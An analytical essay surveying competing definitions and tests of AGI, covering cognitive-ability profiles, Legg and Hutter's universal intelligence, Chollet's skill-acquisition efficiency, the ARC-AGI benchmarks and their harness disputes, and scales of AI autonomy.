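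Fourati also defended the combined measure by comparing it with other tests. GPT-5's 24% on that measure was closer than 58% to its scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, where two versions of the model got about 10% and 18%. But in April, the Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 85% on ARC-AGI-2. If GPT-5.5 still had a zero for memory storage, full marks on the nine other abilities would give it only about 38% on Fourati's measure, so the two scores could be close only if its memory had improved too. The comparison was weak evidence even for GPT-5, since solving puzzles doesn't require a system to remember anything from last week.

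Human profiles are a better test of strict rules like these. Suppose a deaf adult scored zero on auditory processing and full marks on the other nine abilities. The ordinary average would be 90%, the geometric mean 0% if the zero is left as an exact zero, and Fourati's combined measure about 38%. Nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. Fourati is right that an average can hide a serious weakness, but a rule that penalizes every zero equally treats all ten abilities as essential, even though people can be generally intelligent without hearing.

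The choice of mean affects measurements of progress more than it affects whether a system counts as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* requires 100%, and a system reaches 100% on any of these means only if it has full marks on every ability. At Khoja's threshold of 95%, the choice can change the result slightly. A system with full marks on nine abilities and half marks for memory storage has an arithmetic mean of 95% but a geometric mean of 93%. The large differences between the means occur for systems that are still far from the threshold, and for those systems a list of the ten scores is more informative than any of the means.

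### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 avoids a total score and uses a different list. Burnell and colleagues drew on neuroscience and experimental psychology as well as ability testing. Eight of their ten faculties are basic:

- **Perception:** taking in information from the surroundings.
- **Generation:** producing speech, text, movements or computer actions.
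- **Attention:** focusing on what matters for the task.
- **Learning:** gaining knowledge and skills from experience or teaching.
- **Memory:** storing and retrieving information over time.
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions.
- **Metacognition:** monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.
- **Executive functions:** planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic faculties. Mathematics and reading, which account for 20% of the points in *A Definition of AGI*, aren't separate categories. Speed isn't either, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Learning and memory are separate, which is useful in the dispute about notes because a system could do well on memory with a good filing system and still do badly on learning.

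The framework has a three-stage protocol. Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be secret, vary in format and difficulty, and include some that are easy for people and hard for AI. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. In the second stage, a representative sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions. In the third, the testers calculate the percentage of these adults the system beats on each faculty, which gives its cognitive profile.

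A percentile is easier to interpret than a point in *A Definition of AGI* because it compares the system with actual people. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system below the human median on any faculty will probably struggle with some real-world tasks, while one above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many. They are cautious even about a system in the 99th percentile on all ten, since no practical sample of tasks covers everything people can do.

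Beating the median on all ten faculties is a high standard that most people would fail. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. The true share is larger because the faculties are related, but it would still be only one in 11 if scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5. A system could therefore fail this test and still have a better profile than most of the people in the sample.

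The paper contains only hypothetical profiles because good enough tests were not available. Burnell and colleagues saw the largest gaps in tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. To fill them, Google opened a public competition with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. Entrants had from March 17 to April 16 to design tests for any of the five abilities and try them on leading models, and Google scheduled the results for June 1. A month is enough time to write interesting tasks, but very little to show that a task meant to measure attention, for example, does not measure something else. The competition also does not supply the human sample that the protocol needs.

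### Whether a human list fits a machine

Both lists come from studying people, and a structure that holds for people need not hold for machines. An intelligence test works because performance on its questions predicts performance on many others. By testing large numbers of people, psychologists found that someone who can repeat a long list of digits will usually do well on other tasks that need working memory, so a tester can learn a lot from a ten-minute digit test. A machine might repeat digits perfectly for reasons that have nothing to do with those other tasks.

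People who do well on one broad ability tend to do well on the others, but GPT-5's profile is evidence that this pattern doesn't extend to language models. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but showed no ability to form new memories. This combination was normal for a language model released in 2025, though in a person it would indicate a medical disorder.

The same question can test different things in people and machines. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard reasoning test, the test-taker chooses the picture that completes a pattern. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people when given the pictures, but scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the same problems as text, which put them ahead of most people. They also describe an engineer who enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing the logic and found that the models did much worse on the larger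 versions. A person who fails a matrix problem probably hasn't found the rule, but these models often seem to have failed because they couldn't process the picture properly.

GPT-5 lost two points for induction, which is part of reasoning, and two more for visual reasoning, which is part of visual processing. If poor visual perception caused both losses, the profile shows two weaknesses where there is one, and a developer who tried to improve the model's reasoning would be working on the wrong problem. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that its abilities depend on one another and that many tests combine them, but this doesn't tell a reader which ability failed.

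They have two replies to the general objection. The first is that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so a list has to start with human abilities. This is a good reason to use those abilities as a checklist, since a buyer can ask whether a system remembers last week without believing that its memory works like a person's. It is a weaker reason to think that results on ten memory tests will predict the result on an eleventh. The second reply is to test narrow abilities directly, with varied and reworded questions, instead of relying on complex tasks that a system might solve by a workaround. This reduces the risk that a few questions will mislead, though Raven's matrices, which are also a narrow test, still gave misleading results.

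Burnell and colleagues concede that some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for machines, and that machines probably have mental processes people lack. They present their ten faculties as a hypothesis and a practical starting point. They also say that cognitive tests can't replace trying a system on the work it is meant to do, and give GDPval and the Remote Labor Index as examples of work-based tests. This position is more defensible, but it gives up part of the case for testing abilities, which was that the results would predict performance on work nobody has tried yet.

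The scores are most misleading when someone treats them as a machine's IQ. Jolakoski and colleagues needed a single number for machine capability in their mathematical model of how AI affects human thinking. They sorted eight of GPT-5's ten scores into fluid intelligence (46.7%) and crystallized intelligence (66%), then combined these into a value about 54% of their human baseline. They warn that this is a calibration for their model, not a validated comparison of human and machine intelligence. They also point out that the scales don't match, since 100 means a well-educated adult on the machine's scale and an average person on the IQ scale.

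More data could settle part of the argument. *A Definition of AGI* cites work by David Ilić, Gilles Gignac and others, who found that many AI capabilities rise together with the computing power used in training. This somewhat resembles the pattern in people, but it could mean only that larger models are better at most things. The list of human abilities would be much more useful if it predicted failures. For instance, it might predict that systems with low scores for memory storage do worse than equally large models on jobs that require remembering last month's corrections. *A Definition of AGI* profiles two systems, and testing such predictions would take complete profiles of dozens.

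## Testing how efficiently a system learns new skills

GPT-5 got all ten points for mathematics, but a model could do that either by reasoning about new problems or by having practised on millions of similar ones. Companies can make a model better at known tasks by training it on more data, so some researchers define intelligence by how well a system handles tasks that nobody prepared it for.

### Universal intelligence

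Shane Legg, who suggested the term "AGI", and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter put this idea into mathematics in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze with food at the end or a chess opponent. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to learn them from what happens. Its score is

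Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

with one term in the sum for every environment μ in a set E.

- **π** is the agent, described by how it chooses its actions, and **Υ(π)** is its universal intelligence.
- **E** contains every environment that a computer program could generate, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, from 0 to 1.
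- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

Suppose only two environments exist, a guessing game with a complexity of 3 bits and a board game with a complexity of 10 bits. (Real games would need much longer programs.) Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1024. Agent A collects 0.9 of the reward in the guessing game and 0.1 in the board game, so its score is 0.9/8 + 0.1/1024, or about 0.113. Agent B collects 0.5 in the guessing game and 1 in the board game, for a score of about 0.063. Although B has mastered the harder game, A is more intelligent by this measure because the guessing game counts 128 times as much.

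Complicated environments matter more in the full sum because there are so many of them. The weights can't add up to more than 1, so there can be up to 896 10-bit environments alongside the 3-bit one, and together they would weigh 7/8. An agent therefore gains almost nothing by mastering one complicated game, but a lot by learning to cope with hundreds.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity. If half the patients in a drug trial drop out, for example, the simplest assumption is that the drug worked as well for them as for everyone else, but they may have left because it wasn't working. An agent that always assumed the simplest explanation could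 do well on Legg and Hutter's measure and still make bad medical decisions.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no general method can compute even a single K. To find the shortest program that generates an environment, a tester would have to run all the shorter programs and check their output. Some of them never finish, and Turing's work of 1936 implies that no general method can identify all of these in advance. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable". More computing time brings an estimate closer to the true value, but the tester can't tell how close it is. Legg and Veness built a prototype test that estimates the score and used it to compare several artificial agents.

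A more damaging objection is that the ranking depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language in which testers measure program length. Someone could design a language with a built-in command for the board game, so that the board game takes 3 bits and the guessing game takes 10. Agent A's score then falls to about 0.013 and agent B's rises to about 0.125. The measure now rates B as more than nine times as intelligent as A, although neither agent has changed.

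A standard theorem limits how much the choice of language matters, since program lengths in any two such languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits. But a difference of 7 bits changes a weight by a factor of 128, and the fixed number can be much larger. A defender of the definition can insist on a simple and natural language, but then somebody has to decide which languages are natural. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that was formal, objective and usable as a test. Theirs is formal, but the choice of language makes it less objective than it looks, and testers can only approximate it.

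### Chollet's definition

Universal intelligence gives an agent full credit for knowledge that its designers put in. A program with ready-made solutions to a thousand simple games would score at least as well as one that worked them out in a few moves. François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, wanted to separate the two. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a stated range of tasks. It depends on three quantities:

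- **Priors:** the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts learning the task.
- **Experience:** the relevant information it takes in while learning.
- **Generalisation difficulty:** how far the situations it must finally handle differ from those it practised on.

For one task, the core of his formula is

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the full version averages this over many tasks. Suppose two players reach the same standard at a new card game, and the difficulty is 6 units for both. The first brought 1 unit of relevant knowledge and took in 2 from practice, so her score is 6/3, or 2. The second had played similar games for years, which gave him 4 units, and needed another 8 from practice, so his score is 6/12, or 0.5. A tournament would rate them equal, while Chollet's formula rates the first player four times as high.

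Chollet rejects scores on fixed tasks because, with enough built-in knowledge or practice data, developers can reach almost any level of skill at a task they know in advance, and the system may be unable to learn anything else. Deep Blue impressed people partly because a person who plays chess that well must have learned the game and can usually learn other things. Deep Blue's skill didn't show that ability, since its programmers supplied much of its chess knowledge. Even a robot that passed Wozniak's coffee test by making coffee in any kitchen would show flexibility within only one broad kind of task, which Chollet ranks below the generality of people.

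*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) endorses the definition but questions whether everything people mean by "intelligence" reduces to efficient learning. That doubt seems right, and it matters for anyone who wants to use the definition. A system that had absorbed every medical textbook at enormous expense might learn new things slowly but still give excellent advice, and a hospital would want it for that.

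Chollet's formula has the same practical problem as Legg and Hutter's, because it also measures information by the length of programs. Nobody can determine how many bits of relevant knowledge a language model brings to a card game. His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is designed to control these quantities instead of calculating them. The puzzles require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as what an object is and how to count, and they come with very few examples.

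### The grid puzzles

A puzzle in the original benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of coloured grids of at most 30 by 30 cells. The solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids and has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output. It then applies the rule to a new input.

In a typical puzzle of this kind, each input might show several coloured shapes on a black background. Each output shows only the largest shape, moved to the bottom of the grid. The new input contains five shapes that did not appear in the examples. The solver has to delete all but the largest, move that one to the bottom and get every cell right. Most people would work out the rule in a few seconds, and the next puzzle has a different one.

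ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format, but its puzzles are harder to solve with brute computing power. Untrained people can solve all of them. The best entry in the 2025 competition, whose rules favour small and cheap systems, solved 24%. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 competition reached 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%, the bar for the grand prize. The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, gives the same figures. The large commercial models had reached similar scores a few months earlier, with Claude Opus 5 at 90.4% in July.

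These scores are weaker evidence of general intelligence than they seem. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that the company's researchers trained from scratch on ARC data. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one graphics chip. The model solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, and the same approach solved about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. A model trained only on coloured grids can't write a sentence or add up a bill, so the 76% score isn't a measure of breadth.

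Aguilera Briones objects more generally that if the definition of intelligence is tied too closely to one class of puzzle, the benchmark measures aptitude for those puzzles. The small model is a good example, and Chollet's own theory explains what went wrong. The researchers gave the model extensive practice on augmented versions of the training puzzles, and an accuracy score doesn't adjust for that experience.

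Accuracy also doesn't measure how efficiently a system reaches a solution. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the benchmarks, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. A test of efficient learning should account for this difference, and the third version of the benchmark tries to do so.

### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

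ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games. At each step the system receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of allowed moves. It gets no instructions or examples, so it can learn only by seeing what its moves change. Each game has several increasingly difficult levels.

In one game, the player has to turn a container to the right side and then pour paint from it to reproduce a picture in the corner of the screen. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 played it. The model had identified the action that turned the container by the fourth step and the one that poured the paint by the sixth, but it never connected the two with the picture. GPT-5.5 tentatively misidentified another game, about key combinations, as *Breakout*, the arcade game with a paddle and a wall of bricks.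 Its prior knowledge hurt its performance because it wasted its moves on the wrong game's rules.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, measures intelligence by action efficiency, the number of moves a system needs to solve a game on first contact. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. The score for each level is

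(human moves / AI moves)²

up to a maximum of 1, and later levels count for more. If people need 10 moves and the system needs 20, it gets 25% for the level. If it needs 50, it gets 4%. Squaring the ratio makes it pointless to win by trying everything.

When ARC Prize (2026) announced the benchmark with the line "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%," the human figure meant that people managed to solve every game, not that an ordinary person would score 100%. OpenAI estimated the average tester's score at 48%, which is what a player would get by taking 44% more moves than the baseline on every level. The cap on each level's score also lowers human scores. Someone who needs 8 moves on one level and 12 on another, when the baseline is 10 for both, matches the baseline in total moves but scores only 85%, because the fast level earns no bonus.

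Accounts of the baseline also differ. The Decoder's article says it came from the second-best of ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize described it as the median number of moves among players who completed the level, based on tests with about 500 members of the public. The median is much easier to beat than the second-best of ten. Under either definition, players who gave up don't lower the standard.

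ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves, so a system may think for any length of time between them. This is a sensible way to compare people and machines, because there is no common unit for their thinking, but it leaves out most of what the machine costs. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra's best run cost $18,817. The benchmark has 135 games, 25 of them public. Even if the run had covered all 110 non-public games, it would have cost $171 per game, nearly ten times the roughly $18 a person received for completing one. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can "as efficiently as a human can", so whether a system qualifies depends on whether the tester measures efficiency in moves or money.

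### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The best score at release was 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6, according to an April revision of the benchmark paper. The first version reported 0.37%, for a different model. The table shows later scores on the games that ARC Prize uses to verify scores. The December figures are from Faisal.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
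| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

Astra needed 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline on average when it could use OpenAI's context management. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games. It now finds that a leading model tends either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as a person.

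Some of the improvement may come from practice on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on games of the same type. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 tied with two other models and improved on its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules before its first move when a puzzle used common mechanics, but did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this fits training on data from the genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

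Counting moves does not account for what a system knew beforehand. Chollet's formula counts all relevant prior knowledge against a system, but the ARC-AGI-3 score starts counting at the first move of each game. A company could train a model on ten million practice games, and the score would not be adjusted for that practice. Some prior knowledge is fair, since people also have years of experience with games. A stricter test would use games in a genre in which nobody had published a game when the model finished training. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. That is closer to such a test, but the game is a sequel, and the training data probably included a great deal about the original.

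### A model, or a model with its software

OpenAI's context management, which preserves private reasoning between moves, raised Astra's score more than increasing its reasoning effort did. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's setup, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. In the standard harness, Astra unexpectedly scored higher at "none" (35.2%) than at "low" (17.5%). Perhaps with private reasoning off, the model reasoned in its notes, which the standard harness let it keep.

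Testing a model with as little software as possible is meant to avoid crediting it with the intelligence of the people who wrote its harness. The Decoder's launch article describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness written by hand for one known game, scored 97.1%. The same setup scored zero on an unfamiliar game, because the programmers had built their solution to the first game into the harness and the model could not solve the second without such help. Chollet argues that a real AGI shouldn't need this help, since ordinary people play the games without it.

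*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a less specific harness that makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and plan with it. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the harness reached 99% on the public games without any change to the models' weights. The score is self-reported, anyone can study the public games, and the team retried games that scored below 80 with another model and kept the better result. The method is still general enough that a good scientist would recognise it, so it is hard to say whose intelligence the score reflects.

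OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues for testing the whole system. The company's models learn in training to rely on their earlier reasoning, and its products let them keep it. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every move, and it could no longer see its oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. TNW objects that OpenAI sells a model, while an assembled system achieved the 99.9% score, but concedes that any developer can use the same settings.

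Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that developers made for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He allows general settings open to every customer, as long as testers report them and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, though it still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

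His definition supports this compromise. Any knowledge of the games built into a harness counts as a prior, and a larger prior lowers the efficiency score. Software that only passes a model's earlier reasoning back to it contains almost no such knowledge, so it barely lowers the score. A solver written for one game contains nearly the whole solution. Zeng and colleagues' harness is somewhere in between.

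The 99.9% figure is therefore the better evidence for the claim that Astra can learn unfamiliar games in as few moves as people, while the 62.7% figure is better for comparing companies' models. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness where it could write and run code, and it built tools such as a maze solver. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats that run as a result for the model and its tools together, which seems right.

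### Replacing a test that systems have passed

ARC Prize has replaced its benchmark twice and, Faisal reports, plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Critics could object that whenever a system passes, the people who deny that it is AGI write a harder test.

Chollet replied in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model did well on ARC-AGI-1, that the goal had not changed. In his view, AGI will have arrived when people can no longer come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for machines. Each benchmark is a collection of such tasks, and when systems solve them, he looks for others. If he finds some, the systems were not yet AGI.

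ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It repeated this when Astra saturated it, on the day OpenAI's president welcomed the AGI era, and added that the games are closed and predictable, unlike the real world. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on the benchmark, had explained in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that he would be very confident AGI doesn't exist if the benchmark were unsolved, but that solving it wouldn't mean AGI exists.

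So the charge fails as an accusation of bad faith, but Donkers' second claim is too strong. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% partly because of the harness, and a low score counts against a system only if the system caused it.

A different weakness of Chollet's rule is that nobody can ever confirm that a system has met it. If researchers spend a year looking for an easy task that defeats the machine and find none, the machine may be AGI, or they may not have looked in the right place. The rule also sets no threshold for how many failures are acceptable. Under a strict reading, one unimportant task that people find easy, such as a picture puzzle that the machine misreads, would be enough to deny that a system is AGI, however much else it could learn. A claimant and a critic would need to agree in advance on how many such failures to allow and how long to search for them.

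ARC-AGI-4 could make the charge harder to answer. Faisal describes it as a test of the "invention gap", with tasks that require genuinely new ideas. Most people rarely have such ideas and would struggle to produce one in a 90-minute session. If untrained members of the public can do the new tasks, ARC-AGI-4 will fit the rule that Chollet has used since 2024. If only inventors and scientists can, ARC Prize will have changed the comparison group from ordinary people to experts, and failing the test will not mean the same thing as failing earlier versions.

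## Testing whether a system can work without people directing it

Autonomy-based definitions of AGI require more than the ability to learn. A system could learn every new game in as few moves as a person and still do nothing until someone started it. But people use "autonomy" for at least four different abilities, and a system can have one of them without the rest.

### Four things called autonomy

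A program that keeps a firm's books is autonomous in the weakest sense if it can finish a task without help, such as reconciling March's accounts after a single instruction. In a stronger sense, it also chooses what to do. It might choose only subgoals, such as asking a supplier for a missing invoice, or the goal itself, such as deciding that the firm needs new prices. It could also keep itself running by repairing itself when a change to the bank's website breaks it, and by paying for its own computing power. It could even improve without human engineers, for example by rewriting its own software.

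AI companies use "agent" both for systems that finish tasks on their own and for systems that choose their own steps. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition, systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition requires a language model to "dynamically direct" its own processes and use of tools. A program that completed a task by following a fixed script would fit OpenAI's wording but not Anthropic's.

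Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy and goal complexity on separate scales. The autonomy scale runs from a system that can act only as its user dictates to one that does every task without oversight. The goal complexity scale runs from systems with no goal, through systems that break a goal into subgoals, to systems that can generate their own goals and interpret vague instructions. A lift that runs all day unsupervised is near the top of the autonomy scale but near the bottom of the goal complexity scale.

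### Which definitions require which

Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 definition, which TRT World quotes, requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", along with the ability to solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. "Self-control" suggests that the system directs its own work, but the definition doesn't specify who sets the goals or how much control is reasonable. It also doesn't require a system to improve its own design, since a system can learn to solve new problems without redesigning itself.

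OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". Aguilera Briones rates the Charter only "partial" for explicitness about autonomy because he thinks readers have to infer its position from the idea of replacing a worker. It states the requirement explicitly, but "partial" still seems right because the Charter doesn't specify how autonomous a system must be.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre treats autonomy as one of three equal parts of AGI. His essay *Keep the Future Human*, first posted in 2023 and later revised, describes AGI as the intersection of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, a combination he considers unique to humans so far. The chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets a much higher bar for "full" AGI, which has to do essentially all human cognitive work at the level of top experts, "autonomously and with no needed help or oversight". Aguirre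 concedes that no human could do this. An ordinary competent adult therefore has the three properties but falls far short of full AGI, so anyone who cites Aguirre's definition has to say which standard they mean.

OpenAI has also used a five-stage scale, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024: chatbots, reasoners, agents that can take actions, innovators that can aid invention, and organisations, meaning AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Autonomy enters at the third stage. The order isn't strict, because AlphaFold helped scientists make discoveries without being an agent. None of the stages is labelled AGI, so anyone using the scale to define AGI has to choose which stage counts.

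Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, objects that such ladders describe progress without measuring it, and proposes numerical thresholds instead. He scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes. "Full AGI" requires at least 0.90 for autonomy, generality and planning, 0.85 for memory and 0.60 for self-revision, with lower minimums for most of the others. The system must also maintain its performance while websites and software libraries change around it, with "zero human patches". A lower level of the scale defines this as keeping 80% of the original performance for seven days. The system must also find and install a new tool and then do better on tasks that need it, and the improvement must disappear when testers remove the tool.

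| Definition | Finishes tasks without help | Chooses subgoals or goals | Keeps itself running | Improves without engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel and Pennachin | Implied | Implied by "self-control" | Not stated | Learns new problems only |
| OpenAI's Charter | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Aguirre's full AGI | Yes | Subgoals, through planning | Not stated | Learns new skills only |
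| OpenAI's five stages | From the third stage | Probably by the fifth | Perhaps by the fifth | Not stated |
| Chojecki's full AGI | Yes | Subgoals, through planning | Yes | Yes |

Chojecki's method credits self-improvement only for gains beyond those of a frozen copy of the system. Suppose a system's score rises from 0.78 to 0.84 after it revises itself, while the frozen copy rises from 0.78 to 0.80 over the same period. The revision gets credit for only 0.04, because the other 0.02 would have happened anyway. A separate coefficient divides a system's overall gain by the resources it spent, so a system that improved by 0.04 for $10,000 would rate twice as high as one that needed $20,000. Full AGI requires this coefficient to stay above a threshold, but testers must choose the threshold themselves and publish it in advance.

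Chojecki's autonomy axis is weaker. It counts the actions a system takes on each task without interruption, divides that count by a cap, and averages the results. With a cap of 100, a system that finishes every task in 20 unaided actions has a raw score of 0.2, while one that takes 100 unaided actions on every task and fails has a raw score of 1. Fixed scripts are the lowest level on the scale, but they need an autonomy score of at least 0.95 on their own workflows, which is more than full AGI needs. His experiments are synthetic, so they don't show how close any real system is to AGI.

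### Whether autonomy belongs in the definition

A practical argument for including autonomy is that systems that do equally good work can have very different effects on employment depending on how much direction they need. A system that needs direction at every step can still replace workers if the steps are long enough. If a bookkeeping program needs a minute of someone's attention after each minute of work, one person can run two copies. If it works for nine minutes between one-minute instructions, one person can run ten, and the firm needs far fewer bookkeepers even though the program still needs regular direction.

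The other argument is about risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute transactions worth millions of dollars. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) ranks agents by how little they depend on user input and developer-written code, and links each step up to more risk. A definition of AGI that ignored autonomy would put the two advisers in the same category, so it would be a poor warning of the risk a system poses.

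Opponents reply that autonomy is a permission people grant when they deploy a system. Morris and colleagues point out that a company could build an AGI and choose not to let it run on its own. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. A developer can change that without changing the model or its tools. The paper's example is an agent that helps someone study the economic impact of generative AI. One version suggests search terms while the user does the research, and another writes the whole report alone.

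Simple devices can be autonomous too. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that has only a calculator but runs in the background all day, doing sums without supervision. They call it high in autonomy but low in agency, meaning the capacity to act intentionally, because it has only one tool. An agent with many more tools that often stops to ask its user for feedback would be high in agency but low in autonomy.

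The calculator example shows that autonomy isn't enough for AGI, but not that a system can be AGI without it. No definition in the table would count a calculator as AGI, because they all require other things as well. The point about permission is stronger, but it applies only to definitions that depend on what people let a system do. A surgeon who must get approval before every operation is still able to operate. Similarly, a definition can require that a system be *able* to work alone, and testers can check this by lifting the restrictions somewhere it can do no harm.

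People also tend to let a system act on its own only once it can do so competently. *Keep the Future Human* attributes the limited autonomy of earlier AI systems partly to design but largely to incompetence, since nobody would entrust complex actions to software that couldn't manage them. If a system isn't allowed to work alone, that is therefore some evidence that it can't, though an employer may have other reasons to be cautious.

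People can still disagree about whether a system is AGI if it answers any question better than an expert but loses track of a project after a day. Someone interested in knowledge might call it AGI, while someone planning for unemployment or accidents probably wouldn't. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition may require autonomy, exclude it or grade it, as long as it is explicit, because otherwise nobody can tell whether answers to prompts count. That seems the right standard, and many popular definitions of AGI don't meet it.

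### Whose role the scales describe

Scales of autonomy predate the current debate over defining AGI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea vehicles and to the car industry's levels of driving automation. Most of the newer scales for AI have five or six levels, but they grade different things.

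| Level | Role of the AI (*Levels of AGI*) | Role of the user (Feng and colleagues) | What an employer permits (ExxonMobil) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool: automates minor subtasks | Operator: makes the plan and directs the work | Does one small task when called |
| 2 | Consultant: does substantial work when asked | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work | Gives advice, and people act on it |
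| 3 | Collaborator: works as an equal partner | Consultant: gives preferences and feedback | Acts under supervision |
| 4 | Expert: leads, with human guidance | Approver: resolves problems and approves major actions | Pursues goals that people set |
| 5 | Agent: works fully autonomously | Observer: can only watch or switch it off | Operates within policies that people set |

*Levels of AGI* uses "consultant" to mean that the AI gives advice when a person asks for it, but in Feng and colleagues' scale the person is the consultant and the AI does most of the work. A company that advertised a "consultant-level" agent could therefore mean either.

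Morris and colleagues also estimate how capable a system has to be before each role is likely to work. "Competent AGI", the level they think best fits most earlier ideas of AGI, is enough for a system to act as an equal partner. Full autonomy probably needs "Virtuoso AGI", the paper's original name for Level 4 of its grid, or superintelligence. On their account, a machine could be AGI and still be unsuited to working alone, which the Charter's definition rules out. They add that a system may be ready for more autonomy at tasks where it is unusually strong.

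ExxonMobil's scale is half of a larger scheme in *Separating Capability from Permission*, in which Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate what an agent can do from C1 to C5 and what the company allows it to do from A1 to A5. One of their agents finds gaps in data from drilling sensors, looks for the cause and can start a job to fill them. They rate it C4 because it breaks a goal into steps and coordinates several other agents. The company runs it at A3, with a person approving consequential actions, because a bad repair job could corrupt other data. A second agent helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. They rate it C3, but the company lets it only give advice because nobody can undo a wrong decision about equipment that is down a well.

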